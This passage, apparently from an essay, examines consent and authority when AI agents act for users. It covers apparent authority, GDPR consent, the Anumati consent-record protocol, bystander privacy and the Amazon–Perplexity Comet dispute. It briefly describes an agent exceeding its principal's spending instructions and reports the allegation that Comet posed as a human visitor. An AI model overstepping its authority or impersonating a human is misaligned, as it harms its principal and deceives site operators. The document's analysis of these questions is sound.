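Suppose Rosa tells a human assistant to spend no more than €50 on storage. She has also written to the storage company, naming him as her buyer and mentioning no limit. He orders a plan for €90. He had no actual authority to do so, but he probably had apparent authority, in which case Rosa has to pay.

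Actual authority concerns what Rosa really allowed, but it is closer to communicationism than to attitudinalism, with the signal going to her assistant instead of the recipient. A decision she keeps to herself gives him no authority, and she normally has to let him know before she can take it away. Apparent authority resembles Bolinger's account, since Rosa has to answer for what she led the company to believe, whether or not she meant it. The belief has to trace back to her own behaviour, so her assistant cannot acquire apparent authority just by saying that he has it, for much the same reason that the nurse's word gave the doctor no permission.

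According to Rida, European law treats a software agent as a technical means of expressing someone's will, with no legal personality. An agreement made through the agent binds the user only within the authority she gave, subject to apparent authority. If the agent exceeds clear instructions, the other party generally cannot enforce the agreement against her, and any claim shifts towards the company that supplied the tool. The usual grounds for invalid consent still apply, but they can take new forms. For instance, a faulty recommendation might cause a mistake, and an interface that pushes people to click might amount to fraud.

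Rida concludes that it is always a person who consents. This is too strong if it means that somebody consents with every click. If Rosa's assistant went beyond its instructions and she did nothing to mislead the service, it is more accurate to say that nobody consented.

American law may be less protective, since the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act can bind a person to a contract her software made without her knowledge. But a contract can bind her even if she hasn't consented in the sense that concerns philosophers. A court might make Rosa pay for a storage plan because the seller relied on the order, but that wouldn't mean she had permitted anyone to scan her pictures.

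### Consent in European data law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent to the use of personal data as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made "by a statement or by a clear affirmative action". Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count.

The definition requires an outward act, so it rules out pure attitudinalism. It is less clear whether the definition is communicative or hybrid, because "indication" has two meanings. A broken thermometer that reads 20 degrees in a freezing room indicates 20 degrees in one sense, but in another it indicates nothing about the room. If a click can indicate wishes that the person doesn't have, the definition is communicative, with added conditions for validity. If the person must actually have those wishes, it is hybrid. Companies have a practical reason to favour the communicative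 reading, because they must be able to demonstrate that a person consented and can keep a record only of the click.

A general delegation is hard to fit within the definition. "Accept whatever terms you need to" is a statement, but it is hardly specific or informed consent to having pictures scanned for image search. An instruction that named this use would be more likely to qualify. However, the service may not need Rosa's consent for everything, because the GDPR also lets companies process data on other grounds, such as when they need it to perform a contract.

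### Automating both sides

In *AI and the Ethics of Automating Consent*, Jones, Kaufman and Edenberg consider whether technology could fix online consent. They discuss two ways software could help: by notifying people on behalf of the company that wants their data, and by choosing and communicating consent on behalf of those people. They accept that either might improve on the usual arrangement, in which a website shows its terms and the visitor accepts them or leaves. Cameron (2018) summarises their argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Consent*.

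But Jones, Kaufman and Edenberg think AI also worsens the underlying problem. AI systems find unforeseen connections in data and new uses for it, so companies struggle to tell people what they would be agreeing to. In social settings, the systems can draw out personal information in unexpected or even manipulative ways. They conclude that the aim should be a developing partnership between the two parties, based on responsive design and continual consent.

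Unforeseen uses are a strong reason not to rely on agents to read the terms. Rosa's assistant can read forty pages in a few seconds, but it cannot find a use that the service has not yet thought of. Continual consent would help, since the service would have to ask again before doing something new. If it asked too often, though, Rosa would soon approve its requests without reading them. An assistant could answer the minor requests within limits she had set and bring her only the new ones, but it would then be very important that it judged correctly which requests were minor.

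### What a consent record can prove

In *Anumati*, Ravi Kiran Kadaboina proposes a detailed record of what one agent has agreed to with another. Kadaboina had earlier built a system that recorded exactly which version of a company's terms each user had accepted. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. The records proved that people had accepted the terms, but not that they had understood or followed them. Kadaboina calls such records proof of acceptance, and contrasts them with proof of adherence, in which the relevant clause is cited each time an agent acts.

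Applied to Rosa's storage service, the protocol would work like this:

1. The service publishes its terms in a form that software can read, with a separate entry for each clause and a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text.
2. Rosa's assistant records, for every clause, whether it understood the clause and whether it disputes it. It then accepts the terms, rejects them or accepts them conditionally.
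3. If it disputes a clause, the service has to block the functions which that clause governs, while leaving the others available.
4. Before each use of the service, the assistant records which clause it checked, what it decided and why.
5. If the service changes its terms, or the assistant's model, tools or settings change, the assistant may have to consent again.

In a demonstration, a marketing agent accepted a data service's terms, which prohibited combining data for behavioural profiling. The protocol then blocked the agent's request labelled as profiling but allowed a second request, for statistical analysis. Kadaboina also used a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach within set limits, and found no way for an agent to use a service without a record of full or conditional acceptance.

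This shows that the protocol enforces its own rules, but not that Rosa agreed to anything. The record names her as the principal, but the entries marked "understood" and the reasons for each decision come from the assistant. If the assistant were mistaken, the record would look just as tidy. Two runs on the same terms could also produce different records, because the demonstration used a language model to interpret the clauses. *Anumati* recommends a more predictable method for real use. Digital signatures, which are optional and were not used on the demonstration's consent record, can show that nobody altered a record after signing. They cannot reveal whether both parties agreed to rewrite the history, although lodging fingerprints of the records with an outside register could help.

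So *Anumati* overstates the legal value of such records when it says they prove both agreement and compliance. They are good evidence of what the assistant accepted and the reasons it gave. On a communicative account, the service would still need a signal from Rosa that the assistant could accept terms for her. On an attitudinal or hybrid account, her decision to let it do so matters too.

Europe's updated rules on digital identity, known as eIDAS 2, could supply the missing signal. Rida explains that a person's digital wallet could carry an attestation stating, for example, that a named agent may spend up to €100 on her behalf. A shop could check this without relying on the agent's own claim. The attestation would be strong evidence of authority and could make it reasonable for the shop to rely on the agent, but it would not show that Rosa had read what she was authorising. As of December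 2025, the EU was still putting the system in place.

### People who never dealt with the agent

Suppose one of Rosa's albums shows her neighbour Ines at a party. The storage service scans Ines's face along with everything else. Ines has never used the service or the assistant, and may not know that the picture exists. Cameron reports that Jones, Kaufman and Edenberg foresaw this difficulty with connected devices and called it the "Internet of other people's things". A visitor to a house full of sensors may have no direct relationship with the companies that collect her data, and no screen where she can refuse.

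Rosa has no authority over whatever claim Ines has to the use of her own face, so neither a wallet attestation nor a consent record shows that Ines has consented. An attitudinalist can say Ines has consented if she has already decided that she doesn't mind such scanning. On a communicative account, she can't consent until she does something that permits the scanning, and nobody has given her an occasion to. Her silence doesn't count as consent, because she doesn't know there is anything to object to.

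Anthropic wants Claude to care about people who are not its principals. When Claude negotiates for someone, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. Such consideration would benefit Ines, but it doesn't replace her consent. An agent might correctly judge that scanning her face would do her no harm and still lack her permission. It can often avoid the problem by leaving the party pictures where they are or using a service that doesn't scan faces.

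Keeping better records can further reduce bystanders' privacy. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* reports that workshop experts wanted to trace approvals and other decisions, since a supervisor may see only an agent's final output while another company holds the logs. The experts also warned that logs can become a form of surveillance. A log that preserved the party picture to show what Rosa had approved would store Ines's face a second time. The report suggests keeping routine data separate from evidence that regulators need, and letting each reviewer see only what is relevant.

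### Permission to use someone else's site

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over its shopping agent, Comet, raises the converse question of whether a user's permission is enough for an agent to act on someone else's site. As of December 2025, Perplexity disputed the claims and said such agents help shoppers save time and get better deals. Rida notes that Amazon, which was experimenting with its own shopping assistants, wanted agents to deal with its site "on its terms".

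The customer cannot waive Amazon's rights over its own site, but Perplexity can reply that Amazon already lets her use it. If the agent is only a means of expressing her will, as European law has it, then she is the one visiting the site, and changing the tool she uses should no more require Amazon's permission than changing her keyboard would.

But permission to do something is not permission to do it in every way, as Tilton and Ichikawa argued about the visitors who came to inspect the windows. A shop can welcome a customer and refuse to admit her robot. An express refusal matters a great deal where convention is unsettled, as it is for shopping agents, because it leaves little room to argue about what the original welcome implied.

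A US federal appeals court took a similar view in 2016, in Facebook's case against Power Ventures, a site that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. Users had allowed Power to enter their Facebook accounts, but the court held that their permission was not enough once Facebook had told Power in writing to stop. It compared Power to a man whose friend lends him the key to her safe-deposit box. If he brings a shotgun to the bank and the bank bans him, he can't go back in merely because he still has her key.

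If Comet posed as a human visitor, as Amazon alleges, Amazon's failure to block those visits is poor evidence that it allowed them, because a company cannot refuse an agent it mistakes for a person. Under Ibrahim and Li's rule that agents should not impersonate their users, Comet would have had to identify itself, and Amazon could then have refused it. Whether a large shop should be free to turn away every agent but its own is a separate question about competition, and the answer depends on what rights Amazon ought to have over its site.
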